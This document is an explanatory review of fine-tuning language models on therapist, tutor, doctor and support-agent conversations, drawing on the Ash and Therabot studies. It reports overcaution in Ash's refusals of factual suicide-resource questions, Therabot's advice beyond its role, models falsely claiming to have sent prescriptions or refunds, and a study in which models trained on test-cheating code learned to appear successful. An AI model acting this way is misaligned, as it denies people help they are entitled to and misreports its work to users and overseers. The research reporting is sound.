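| Average anxiety score (0–21) | 13.1 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| Effect size for anxiety | | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The effect size here is Cohen's d, which divides the average change by a measure of how much scores vary. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. At six weeks, about 2% of respondents had got worse on each questionnaire.

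Outcomes differed widely between participants, which the averages do not show. Hull and colleagues used a statistical model to group participants by how their depression, anxiety, social support and activity changed together. The model placed 57.2% in a group that did not respond, 37.1% in one that improved and 5.7% in one that improved rapidly.

The participants were also a selected group. The researchers began with 1,808 records and excluded 563 as possibly fraudulent. Another 344 people declined to take part, 56 had technical problems and 546 did not meet the clinical criteria. The results include only people who completed at least one follow-up questionnaire, so anyone who gave up on Ash before then is missing.

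The study's biggest weakness is its lack of a control group. People tend to look for help when they feel especially bad, and many then improve without it. The study admitted only people whose scores were high at the start, which makes a later fall more likely even if Ash did nothing. Almost a quarter of participants were also seeing a therapist, and more than a third were taking psychiatric medication.

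Hull and colleagues argue that the improvement among Ash's users was larger than the placebo effects and rates of natural recovery in earlier research. This gives some reason to run a controlled trial, but the people in the earlier studies may have differed from Ash's users in how ill they were or what other help they had. Researchers have already run a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot trained on dialogues written by experts.

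The pattern of use is also hard to interpret. Only 106 participants used Ash at all between six and twelve months, yet the average improvement lasted. Ash may have taught people something lasting, or they may have recovered for other reasons. Heavier use during a two-week period was associated with larger falls in symptoms in the two groups that improved, but with smaller falls or with rises among those who did not respond. People who are feeling worse may turn to the chatbot more often, but the study cannot rule out that heavy use was bad for some of them.

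Even if Ash did help, the pilot could not show that the therapy transcripts were responsible. Clinicians' annotations also shaped Ash, and by September 2026 the product had 18 active safety guardrails. A trial could isolate the effect of the transcripts by giving some people Ash and others a version with the same general model, annotations and guardrails but no transcripts.

There is less evidence of benefit in the other fields. Neither TeachLM's evaluation nor the study of English tutoring measured what students learned. In customer support, economists found that human agents worked faster with suggestions from a model trained on agents' chats, but the model did not replace them.

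### How Ash handles danger

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December. All the users had agreed to share their data for research. The chatbot itself can respond to a risk, and a separate program monitors the user's messages and displays crisis resources.

The team wanted to find conversations in which both layers had failed. A judge model screened every conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and clinicians reviewed those that it flagged and the separate program had missed. They confirmed a risk in 80 of these. In 77, Ash had still offered a crisis line or similar help. In the other three, all about self-injury without suicidal intent, the user received no crisis resources in that conversation.

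The judge model could also have missed cases, so clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing how the software had classified them. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and Ash had offered crisis resources in every one. With no failures in 600, the true failure rate is probably below 0.5%. A rate of 0.5% would mean 100 failures in 20,000 conversations, so the audit supports a low rate but is too small to confirm one as low as three in 20,000.

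Offering a phone number is also a minimal standard. Stamatis and colleagues point out that good clinical care involves more than a crisis script, and they did not grade the rest of the conversation in their audit.

They also compared Ash with six general models from 2024 and 2025, using 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They turned off Ash's separate guardrails, sent each prompt 100 times and had another model judge the replies. That model classified 6.2% of Ash's replies as harmful, compared with 17.2% for DeepSeek V3, the best of the others, and 52.0% for GPT-5.1, the worst.

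Ash's lead was uneven, and DeepSeek V3 did better on drug prompts, where 4.1% of its replies were harmful, compared with 9.9% of Ash's. When the researchers added that the request was for a presentation, the share of Ash's replies about self-harm that were harmful rose from 0.4% to 10.0%, about the same as Gemini 3 Flash's.

Some of Ash's caution also looks excessive. When asked how many people die by suicide in the United States each year, Ash answered directly 7% of the time, while the three GPT-5 models always did. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, it answered directly 25% of the time, compared with at least 84% for those models. Ash may have picked this up from therapists, who often respond to a question by asking what prompted it, but the person asking may need the resources. Ash did better when users asked for advice about their own suicidal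 thoughts, answering directly 93% of the time, compared with 80% for each of the GPT-5 models.

The guardrails were off, so the benchmark results must come from the model itself. They still combine the effects of the therapy transcripts with those of the expert annotations, which were partly about safety.

Three of the pilot's five authors are current or former employees of Slingshot AI, one holds advisor shares and the fifth has received a research grant from the company. Four of the audit's six authors are employees. An independent team has more reason to test explanations that would embarrass the company, though these ties do not make the findings wrong.

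### What fine-tuning can damage

Fine-tuning can also remove abilities the general model had. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, trained three small models on 9,600 questions with short factual answers, using technical documents in one experiment and recent biomedical articles in another. The models learned many of the facts but also became terse in unrelated situations.

After fine-tuning, the median reply on an instruction-following test fell from 190 words to 20, and the share of instructions the models followed fell by an average of 45 percentage points. Scores on mathematics, reasoning and coding tests dropped by 28 to 36 points. One task was to write a letter, all in lower case, urging a friend to vote. The original model wrote a 155-word letter. The fine-tuned model wrote "Please go and vote in the upcoming election", which is neither a letter nor all in lower case.

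Fine-tuning damaged how the models responded more than what they knew. Their scores on a broad multiple-choice test barely changed when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers instead of having them write one. The answers in the training data averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' answers to general requests averaged about 340, and the fine-tuned models seem to have learned that answers should be short.

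Practitioners' replies are often just as short, as in Wang and colleagues' transcripts. *Mind Companion* (2026), a study of a therapy agent, used German therapy sessions in which therapists' replies at emotionally important moments averaged 30 words, even after the researchers had removed the briefest ones. GPT-5.2's replies at the same points averaged 84 words. A model fine-tuned on such sessions could learn to be brief even when a client asks for a careful explanation.

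A therapy chatbot needs to follow instructions. Developers use them to tell the model to give the right crisis number, reply in the client's language or avoid advice about medication. If fine-tuning makes the model sound like a therapist but makes it less likely to follow these instructions, it could become more dangerous.

Practitioner logs may do less damage than the factual questions did, because they contain long conversations, which might teach a model to be brief only when the talk resembles therapy. The factual questions looked much more like ordinary requests to an assistant, so it was harder for the models to tell the two apart.

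A direct test would train a model on practitioner logs and measure how well it follows general instructions before and after. Published tests like this are hard to find, and TeachLM's six measures do not include one. The closest is from Yang and colleagues, whose tutor scored at least as well as the original model on four other educational benchmarks, including tests of maths and science tutoring. But those benchmarks were also about teaching, and a penalty during reinforcement learning limited how far the model could drift from its earlier behaviour.

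By contrast, Sonkar and colleagues found in 2024 that training on dialogue between students and tutors made models worse at facts, reasoning and common sense, according to Adak and colleagues. A loss mask would keep a model from learning the students' mistakes, but not from copying the tutors' brevity.

In experiments by Shi and colleagues, updating every weight lowered scores on five general tests by an average of 28 points. Using LoRA instead lowered them by 14 points, but the model learned only about a third as much of the new material.

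Their own remedy worked better. They had the original model answer thousands of general requests, then mixed these answers into the fine-tuning material and penalised the model for moving away from its original probabilities for those answers. The average drop was only 2.4 points, and the model learned the new facts about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning.

The method might also suit practitioner logs, although the team tested it only on factual questions. A developer would have to leave questions from anxious clients or confused students out of the general requests, because the penalty would otherwise pull the model back towards the long, complete answers that the logs are supposed to replace.

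## Errors caused by missing context and a changed setting

A therapist who can nod and watch the client's face can help while saying very little, but the same few words may be useless in a text chat. Practitioners choose replies that suit the setting, what they already know and what they can do besides talk, and a transcript leaves much of this out. A model can therefore copy a reply exactly that was good in the recorded conversation but is wrong in the new one.

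### Therabot's three versions

Developers at Dartmouth College trained their therapy chatbot, Therabot, on three kinds of conversation. Nick Jacobson, a clinical psychologist who began the work in 2019 with the psychiatrist Michael Heinz, described all three on the podcasts What's Your Problem? (*Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?*, 2025) and Depresh Mode.

The team first trained its model on hundreds of thousands of conversations from online peer forums about mental health. These were easy to get, and research on cancer survivors had suggested that such forums can help people. To test the model, the team told it that they felt depressed and asked what to do. In Jacobson's paraphrase, the model answered that it felt depressed every day, struggled to get out of bed and wanted its life to be over. On a forum, a message like that could come from a fellow sufferer and even offer some comfort. But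 the forums had no practitioners for the model to imitate, so it learned to write as another person with depression.

The team then switched to thousands of videos that teach psychologists how to conduct therapy. Some showed real patients who had agreed to take part, and others showed actors. When the team typed the same opening, the new model's reply was "mm-hmm". Within about five turns, its replies often traced the user's problems to their parents. Jacobson told Depresh Mode that the model's replies blamed the mother when nobody had mentioned her. Clinicians found only about one reply in ten acceptable.

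Jacobson concluded that the model had learned the patterns in its training data, but that it was the wrong data. Jacob Goldstein, who interviewed him on What's Your Problem?, objected that real therapists learn from the videos used as training data. Jacobson replied that the videos were wrong "for this format". A therapist's "mm-hmm" encourages a client who is already talking, but it doesn't answer a direct question typed into a chat window.

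The change from speech to writing explains the model's "mm-hmm" better than its remarks about parents, because a remark about someone's childhood makes as much sense in writing. The therapists in the videos may have heard about the client's childhood earlier, perhaps in unfilmed sessions, and the model could have copied their conclusions without the history. The videos may also have over-represented therapists who bring up childhood.

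One answer to Goldstein's objection is that trainees see the therapist's nods and the client's reactions, and have teachers to explain why the therapist spoke or stayed quiet, while a text model learns only from the words.

For the third version, the team wrote their own dialogues, including both the client's messages and the replies they wanted from Therabot. They chose techniques that would work by chat, mostly from cognitive behavioural therapy, from manuals for treatments that had succeeded in randomised trials. A second team member reviewed each dialogue. More than 100 people have spent over 100,000 hours on the project. About six months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the team judged that roughly nine in ten of Therabot's replies were what they wanted. They spent the next two years looking for dangerous replies, such as weight-loss advice to someone who might have an eating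 disorder, and writing more dialogues to correct them.

Therabot also changes the order of treatment by starting work on a problem early. A psychologist may assess a client for three to six hours before offering any help, but Therabot's users would not accept answering so many questions without getting help. A model trained on assessment interviews, even excellent ones, would have learned to complete a long assessment first.

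The rise from one acceptable reply in ten to nine in ten may not be due to better data alone, because general models also improved between 2019 and 2022 and the team graded its own work. The two earlier models' replies are stronger evidence of the data's effect, because their faults closely match the conversations the models were trained on.

### What the 2025 trial tested

In March 2025 the team published a trial of Therabot, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues). They enrolled 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave 106 of them access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four weeks without prompts. Users sent an average of 260 messages.

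Symptoms fell more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group at both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports average falls of 51% in depression symptoms, 31% in anxiety symptoms and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. These percentages are changes within the Therabot group, not differences from the waiting-list group. Comparison with a waiting list can't separate the effect of the therapy from the effects of regular attention or the expectation of help. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* notes that people in the eating-disorder group were at risk but did not have an established disorder.

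Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. They were surprised that when some users described symptoms of sexually transmitted infections and asked how to treat them, Therabot gave medical advice instead of sending the users to a doctor. Jacobson considered the advice fairly reasonable, but it was outside Therabot's intended role, so staff contacted those users and recommended that they see a doctor.

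The advice may have come from the general models that were fine-tuned for the trial. Jacobson told Hepburn, in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, that these were Falcon and Llama 2. (According to Valley News (2026), Heinz said instead that the team trained its own model from scratch.) Therapy dialogues would seldom have covered infections, so fine-tuning on them would have left the general models' tendency to answer medical questions largely intact.

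The trial tested the model trained on written dialogues, so its results don't show that training on practitioner logs helps clients. Jacobson said the team would never have considered deploying the model trained on videos. In August 2026, Therabot was still available only in approved research studies, and Heinz has said no generative AI is ready to work fully on its own in mental health.

### Information outside the transcript

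Therabot's remarks about parents may be an example of a wider problem. A doctor has read the patient's chart and examined the patient, a tutor remembers last week's lesson, and a support agent can see the customer's account, but the log may contain only the conclusion they drew from this information. In therapy, much of the missing information is in the client's behaviour. Dominic Candido, a psychologist not involved in Therabot, told Valley News that he had learned over the years to read how a person acts and expresses emotion, which an app that receives only text can't do.

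Suppose a clinic has logs of 1,000 visits in which a patient says, "I've had a cough and a fever for five days." Every doctor listens to the patient's chest without saying so. In 600 visits, the doctor then says, "Your lungs sound clear, so it's probably a virus." In the other 400, the doctor says, "I can hear some crackling, so I'd like you to have an X-ray."

All 1,000 transcripts are identical up to that reply, so training pushes the model towards the same 60–40 split. In a text chat, it will tell about 60% of these patients that their lungs sound clear, although it has no way to hear them.

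This differs from an ordinary disagreement between practitioners because every doctor in the example reported the examination correctly. More visits of the same kind or a bigger model would not help, because the input lacks the information that separates the two groups.

Leo Gao sets out the general argument in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*. If $h$ stands for whatever the practitioner knew that the log leaves out, the probability of a reply is

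$$P(\text{reply} \mid \text{log}) = \sum_h P(\text{reply} \mid \text{log}, h)\, P(h \mid \text{log})$$

The sum averages over every possible value of $h$, here clear lungs and crackling lungs. Sampling a reply from this average is mathematically equivalent to guessing $h$ and then replying as a practitioner would after observing that value. The reply sounds as confident as one based on a real examination, whether or not the guess is right.

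The same gap affects how often the model asks questions. The doctors never needed to ask, "Has anyone listened to your chest?", so a model that copies them won't ask either. Gao adds that a model with more information than the practitioner may instead ask for information it doesn't need, which wastes time but is usually less dangerous. Copying can cause errors even when the model and the practitioner have the same information. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic seldom uses a calculator, and a model that copies this habit will make mistakes if its own arithmetic is worse.

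Gao calls the result miscalibration, meaning the model's confidence doesn't match the information it has. In the clinic example, the model's probabilities perfectly predict what a doctor would say, but they aren't a sound basis for telling a particular patient that their lungs are clear.

### When the model's guess becomes evidence

An invented finding can also distort the rest of the conversation. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model is then trained on records of the expert's choices, without that knowledge. In those records, each box is chosen half the time and there is a prize every time.

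When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because the chosen box always held one in the records, although the correct probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues use the term *self-delusion* for this error, in which the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

A model fine-tuned on recorded consultations may tell a patient "Your lungs sound clear" when nobody has listened to their chest. Suppose the recordings covered 1,000 patients. Of the 600 with clear lungs, 2% had pneumonia, and of the 400 with crackling lungs, 60% did, so the overall rate was about 25%. Without an examination, the new patient's risk is also about 25%. But the model's statement becomes part of the input for its next reply, and doctors who said those words were nearly always talking to someone without pneumonia. The model's later replies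 will therefore suit a patient with a 2% risk, and it may leave out the advice to get help if breathing becomes difficult.

The remedy in *Shaking the foundations* is to treat the model's own words as interventions, which the statistical notation writes as $do(a)$. If $\theta$ is the hidden fact and $a$ is the model's action, then

$$P(\theta \mid do(a)) = P(\theta)$$

A model's statement that a patient's lungs are clear doesn't change the probability of pneumonia, though the patient's later replies or an X-ray can. Standard fine-tuning on conversation logs doesn't teach the model this distinction, because the input includes the practitioner's earlier words, which were evidence of what the practitioner knew.

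Ortega and colleagues show that training can teach a system to treat actions and observations differently, but the developer needs to know which facts influenced which actions. The problem is smaller when the input reveals the hidden fact. For instance, if the patient pasted a recent examination report into the chat, the model could use the finding instead of guessing it.

### Tests of hidden information

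The closest experimental evidence comes from hospital paperwork. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) gave models a short account of a patient's stay and had them write a plain-language summary for the patient. Doctors at a Boston hospital wrote the example summaries, and they knew much more than the short account contained.

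Two senior medical students checked 100 of the doctors' summaries and marked 286 statements that the account contradicted or did not support. Most were probably not mistakes. A doctor might have taken a detail from another part of the record, or known something nobody had written down.

Hegselmann and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on the 100 original summaries and, separately, on versions with the marked statements removed or replaced. Unsupported or false statements fell from 2.60 per summary with the original training data to 1.55 with the cleaned data, while the number of important facts left out stayed about the same. One test account included a patient's use of the diabetes drug metformin but no dose. The model trained on the original summaries generated an instruction to increase the dose to 1,000 mg twice a day.

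The test covered only 20 patients, and the number of errors varied widely between them, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. However, the test supports the theory more directly than most experiments do, because the researchers changed the unsupported statements and kept the same patients.

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, before and after fine-tuning on clinicians' summaries. The researchers also tried *preference training*, which trains a model to favour one reply over another. Software looked for unsupported statements in the model's summaries, the model revised the summaries, and the researchers trained it to favour the revised versions. Clinicians who didn't know which model had written each summary counted the errors.

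| Type of error | Original model | Fine-tuned on clinicians' summaries | After preference training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported medical condition | 8 | 15 | 3 |
| Unsupported procedure | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| Unsupported medication | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Contradicted the account | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| All errors, including other types | 29 | 57 | 15 |

Fine-tuning nearly doubled the errors, and the increase was in unsupported statements, not contradictions. Hidden information would produce this pattern, since the clinicians often wrote things that the account did not mention. A developer who judged the model by how professional it sounded would have thought it had improved, because the clinicians' average rating of the summaries for fluency rose from 4.05 to 4.53 out of 5, but the rating for consistency with the account fell from 4.08 to 3.03.

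Mathematics allows a more controlled test because researchers can decide exactly what the writer of an answer knows. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a model write answers with and without access to the full solution. On a set of 100 difficult problems, words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" appeared an average of 182.5 times per answer when the model could not see the solution and 8.8 times when it could.

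The team then fine-tuned the model separately on two sets of 800 correct answers, one written without the solution and one with the solution in view. Training on the first set barely changed the model's score on AIME24, a competition mathematics test, which went from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on the second set cut it to 20.2%. The model had learned to write as if it already knew the answer. The answers in the second set were also about six times shorter, so the missing working steps could explain part of the drop.

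In other recent work, a "student" model learns from a "teacher" that has extra information. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that under one common form of training, the student can at best match the teacher's behaviour averaged over everything the teacher might have known, which is Gao's point in another setting. *DemoPSD* (2026) explains that even a more capable student can't close the gap with the teacher, because it still can't observe the extra information.

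The harm this causes in practice varies. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) looked for leaks of the teacher's private information on TauBench, which tests AI agents on simulated customer-service tasks. The share of conversations with a leak did not rise as training continued. That is reassuring for the paper's method, but plain fine-tuning on logs works differently. The hospital summaries are closer to that case, because the people who wrote them knew things the model never saw.

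### Claims to be human or to have acted

Some sentences are true only when a particular person says them. A tutor may say, "I found this hard at university too," and a support agent may say, "I'll check with my colleague." A doctor who says, "I've sent the prescription to your pharmacy," has usually just done so, but the order is recorded in a computer system separate from the transcript. A model can learn to give all of these as ordinary replies, whether or not they are true.

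Therabot's forum model copied an identity from its training data when it described its own depression and trouble getting out of bed. Vinyals and Le's helpdesk network copied a claimed ability when it offered to take remote control of a user's computer. In a related error, Seethakantha and colleagues' fine-tuned model wrote hospital summaries describing procedures that the account of the patient's stay did not mention.

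A model's false claim to have done something can do more practical harm than an invented memory of university. A customer who reads that a refund is on its way stops asking for it, and a patient may wait days for a prescription that nobody sent. They have little reason to doubt the claim, because a human practitioner who said the same thing would normally have taken the action.

Developers can train a model not to claim a false identity, as they did with the later Therabot. Jacobson told Hepburn that the team trained it not to talk about itself or return affection. If a user says "I love you", it asks what makes them feel that way. If asked whether it is a real therapist, it answers, "I'm not a human therapist," according to Valley News. The team also chose a name and a cartoon robot to make it obvious that Therabot is a machine. Users still became attached to it, checking in on it as they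 might on a friend, and some gave it a nickname.

If a model claims to have sent prescriptions or issued refunds, a developer can connect it to software that does these things. The training examples then have to include the software's confirmation before the sentence reporting the action. If they include only the sentence, the model may still produce it when the software has failed or was never used.

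### Repairing the examples

The most direct fix is to add the missing information to the input. A hospital could attach the chart and examination findings to each transcript, and a support company could attach the account page that the agent had open. Google's AMIE team had a model infer some of this background from the conversation. The real record is better where it exists, but it won't include what the doctor noticed but didn't write down. Attaching charts also makes patients easier to identify.

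The model must be given the same kinds of information in use as in training. If every training example includes examination findings, but a patient at home has none to provide, the model is again likely to invent them. Gao warns that when a developer forgets to supply some of this information, the output gives no sign that the model is guessing.

A developer can instead remove the replies that depend on hidden information. This worked for Hegselmann and colleagues, but each of the two students spent 30 hours marking the doctors' 100 summaries and another six agreeing on the results. GPT-4, in its best configuration, found only about a fifth of the passages they had marked, and about four in five of the passages it flagged were false alarms. A newer model might do much better, but the students themselves often disagreed about what to mark.

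Deleting a doctor's reply from the middle of a conversation can also leave the patient answering a question that is no longer in the transcript. The developer can avoid this by keeping the reply in the input and setting the loss mask to zero for its words, so the model reads it but doesn't learn to produce it. With either method, though, the model gets no example of what to say instead, and it may fill that gap with something like the medical advice that Therabot gave.

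Developers can also rewrite the reply to make clear what information the model lacks. "Your lungs sound clear" could become "I can't listen to your chest here. Has a doctor examined you since the fever started?" Practitioners seldom needed to say this, so ordinary logs contain few examples. Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests that developers could produce more by showing practitioners only what the model will see and asking them to reply from that.

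Rewritten replies can also teach the wrong lesson. If every one about an examination begins with "I can't", the model may say "I can't" even when the findings are in the chart. The developer therefore needs pairs of similar conversations, with the finding present in one and absent from the other, so that the model learns to check. Someone still has to identify which original replies depended on information missing from the transcript. A statement like "your lungs sound clear" is much easier to spot than a therapist's question prompted by the look on a client's face.

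Preference training can correct the model's own replies after fine-tuning. In Seethakantha and colleagues' experiment, it reduced the errors in the summaries to 15, about half as many as the original model made, but the eight contradictions remained. It also depends on software that can detect unsupported statements. In a hospital summary, the software can compare each claim with a written account. Most therapy sessions have no such account, and a remark that a client's problems began with their mother could be a good interpretation or an invention, depending on what the client had said before the recording began.

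## How poor practice is copied and how far it spreads

Some replies in a log, such as a doctor's "your lungs sound clear", become wrong only when a model repeats them. Others were already poor when the practitioner gave them, and supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce these too. How much harm the poor replies do depends on how many there are, what is wrong with them, and how well the general model would have replied without the fine-tuning.

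### How much practitioners vary

In 2016 Fleming-Dutra and colleagues estimated that about 30% of the antibiotics US doctors prescribed at outpatient visits in 2010 and 2011 were unnecessary. For acute respiratory conditions, such as sore throats and bronchitis, the figure was about half. A transcript of a visit that ended in an unnecessary prescription might give little sign of a problem, since the doctor can ask sensible questions, explain the tablets clearly and leave the patient satisfied. A model trained on these doctors' conversations would learn to recommend antibiotics about as often as they did.

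Therapy has no comparable national figure, but *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) compared sessions labelled high and low quality. It used a general model, Claude 3.7, to score 133 sessions led by human practitioners on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to rate eleven skills of cognitive behavioural therapy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 110 high-quality sessions averaged 0.41 and the 23 low-quality ones averaged 0.13. Claude flagged inappropriate medical or medication advice in 7% of the high-quality sessions and 48% of the low-quality ones. It also flagged practitioners for ignoring a client's serious difficulty in coping with daily life in 21% of the high-quality sessions and 39% of the low-quality ones.

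These sessions don't show how common poor therapy is, because they are demonstration videos from YouTube and Vimeo that teach motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a client's own reasons to change. *Creation, Analysis and Evaluation of AnnoMI, a Dataset of Expert-Annotated Counselling Dialogues* (2023) reports that the compilers labelled the videos mainly by their titles and descriptions. One title was "The Ineffective Physician: Non-Motivational Approach", and *Evaluating motivational interview quality using large language models and hidden Markov models* quotes another, "How NOT to do Motivational Interviewing". Many of the low-quality sessions are therefore bad on purpose, and their number depends on which videos people filmed and allowed the compilers to use.

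The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. The low-quality sessions average 37 utterances and the high-quality ones 80, so practitioners in the low-quality sessions had less time to show eleven skills. The scale measures cognitive behavioural therapy, which the videos were not made to teach. Some of the practitioners are doctors, who may be entitled to give the medical advice that the judge marked as a violation. Still, five of the six expert annotators who answered a survey about realism agreed at least somewhat that the practitioners' lines in the transcripts resembled real practice.

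Peer-support platforms such as Reddit and TalkLife hold many real conversations. Sharma (2024), in *Human-AI Collaboration to Support Mental Health and Well-Being*, found that highly empathic replies were rare on such platforms and that supporters did not become more empathic over time. The supporters are mostly untrained volunteers, so this is weak evidence about therapists. It is still a reason to check whether long-serving practitioners give better replies before favouring theirs.

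### Errors, omissions, bias and pleasing habits

Factual errors are the easiest fault to study, because researchers can invent the facts and control who gets them wrong. In Abreu and colleagues' simulation, the model copied its experts' errors unless it always gave the most likely answer. Always giving the most likely answer helps only when practitioners make different mistakes, so it would not help where most doctors prescribe antibiotics for a cold.

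A missing safety step is harder to find in a transcript than a wrong statement, because there is no text to flag. An editor can spot a wrong dose but may not notice that a therapist failed to ask about suicide when they should have.

The best evidence that models copy omissions comes by analogy from programming. Code is often insecure because the programmer left out a check, such as one on what visitors type before it reaches the database. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with insecure code and no warning. On new requests, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But every training example was insecure, whereas practitioners who forget a safety question with one client usually remember to ask it with others.

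Practitioners may also treat some clients worse than others. Sharma found that women on the peer-support platforms were more empathic towards other women. A model can learn such a difference even if nobody labels the clients by sex or race, because dialect, spelling and the details people mention provide clues. If tutors tend to give the answer early to students who spell badly and encourage the others to keep trying, a model that predicts the tutors accurately has to do the same.

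The evidence for copied bias is also by analogy, and the analogy is looser. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs, and its developers had left race out of the data. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores than their health justified. It reproduced unequal treatment without being designed to, although it was trained on cost records rather than conversations.

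Other habits persist because clients like them. A patient with a cold may be glad to get a prescription, and a client may enjoy hearing that a former partner was entirely to blame. If developers choose training conversations by client satisfaction, they may even favour ones that show these habits.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, tested something similar in programming. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic answers that cheated on automatic tests, for example by changing the test or writing the expected result into the code. A passed test, like a pleased client, suggests that the work is good but doesn't prove it. The resulting model was more likely than one trained on honest answers to respond confidently to questions that required tools it didn't have, and to invent answers about events after its training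 data ended. It had learned to appear successful even in tasks that had no tests to pass. It is unclear whether training on overly agreeable therapists would have a similar effect, because the cheating in the code was deliberate and unambiguous.

### Expert tutors, novices and general models

Copying a practitioner's faults matters less if the general model already had worse ones. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared replies from expert tutors and seven general models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, in 296 maths dialogues where a student had made a mistake. Novice tutors had replied in 76 of the dialogues.

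Human annotators had rated whether each reply recognised the mistake, showed where it was, gave useful guidance and made clear what the student should do next. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun added these ratings together and compared each reply's total with those of the other replies to the same student. The experts scored well above average and the novices well below it. The larger models came close to the experts, while Phi-3, a small model, did about as badly as the novices.

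On these ratings, fine-tuning a large model on the novices' replies would make its replies worse. Many tutoring companies and support centres employ a lot of beginners, so their archives could have this problem even if their best staff are excellent. The models in the comparison are also old. If newer ones are better tutors, even the average reply in an archive may be worse than what the general model already produces.

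The models could still learn from the experts, who pressed students more often than the models did to explain their reasoning or reconsider an answer. Annotators tended to rate replies that did this more highly. The models' replies were longer, more polite and harder to read, and more polite replies tended to get lower ratings. A developer could reasonably want to train on the experts' questions without using the rest of the archive.

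The ratings cover one reply at a time and do not measure what students learned. They also favour replies that spell things out. An expert who asks only "Are you sure?" is rated low for showing where the mistake is, though the student may learn more by finding it. The comparison may therefore understate the experts' lead in a full lesson.

### Therapists and general models

To test how imitating therapists affects a model's skills, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small general model, on human therapists' turns from the Alexander Street transcripts. The original and fine-tuned models then each held short conversations with simulated patients, and a judge model scored them on the same scale as the videos.

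| Skill | Original model | Fine-tuned on therapists' turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding the client | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Warmth and professionalism | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Collaborating with the client | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Choosing a strategy for change | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Asking for and using feedback | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Helping clients reach their own conclusions | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Average of all eleven skills | 0.20 | 0.14 |

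The fine-tuned model got better at two skills and worse at most of the others. The therapists may still have been skilled. They spoke aloud to clients they often knew and could spread their skills over a whole session, while the model had only five replies to show them. The "mm-hmm" that Therabot's second version learned from good therapists would also have scored badly on this test. For a developer, though, the result is the same whether the fault lay in the therapists' practice or in the move to text chat.

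Larger general models start with higher scores, so copying poor practice could lower their scores by more. With only a prompt, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged about 0.76 and 0.78 from the same kind of judge. The high-quality videos averaged 0.41, although their practitioners were demonstrating a different therapy. The judge is also a language model and may give higher scores to the explicit, orderly writing of other language models, so these results can't establish that GPT-5 is a better therapist. They do suggest that a developer should not assume that training GPT-5 on real sessions will improve it.

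Earlier general models had a poor reputation as therapists. *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 with therapists in 259 motivational interviewing sessions labelled as high or low quality. Therapists in the high-quality sessions offered solutions less often than those in the low-quality sessions and asked more about clients' experiences and feelings. Compared with the average human therapist, GPT-4 offered solutions 31.9 percentage points more often and asked about experiences 14.2 points less often. It offered solutions much more often than therapists did even in the low-quality sessions.

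Chiu and colleagues concluded that the models often behaved like low-quality therapists. One likely reason, they suggested, was that training from human feedback had rewarded the models for solving problems. But the models also reflected clients' feelings, needs and strengths back to them more than the average therapist did, which was more typical of good sessions. A revised prompt cut the share of GPT-4's replies that offered solutions from 47.6% to 26.5%, but had little effect on GPT-3.5.

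*Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing* took its human sessions from public videos, which it describes as a mix of educational demonstrations, supervised role plays and real counselling. GPT-4 may therefore have compared badly with therapists who were showing their best work, a higher standard than a typical archive would set.

Newer models have nearly the opposite fault. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the digital health company Sword Health, examined Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra. The team gave each model the beginning of a real therapy transcript, had it write the therapist's next reply, and sorted the replies into ten types. All three models asked for information more often than the human clinicians did, and sometimes kept probing after a client had said enough to move on.

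The models also seldom started teaching clients a practical skill. They would continue a breathing exercise that a human therapist had begun, but they rarely started one when they led a whole session with a simulated client. GPT 5.6 Terra changed most when it led the session, asking for information about half as often and moving much more readily to planning what the client should do.

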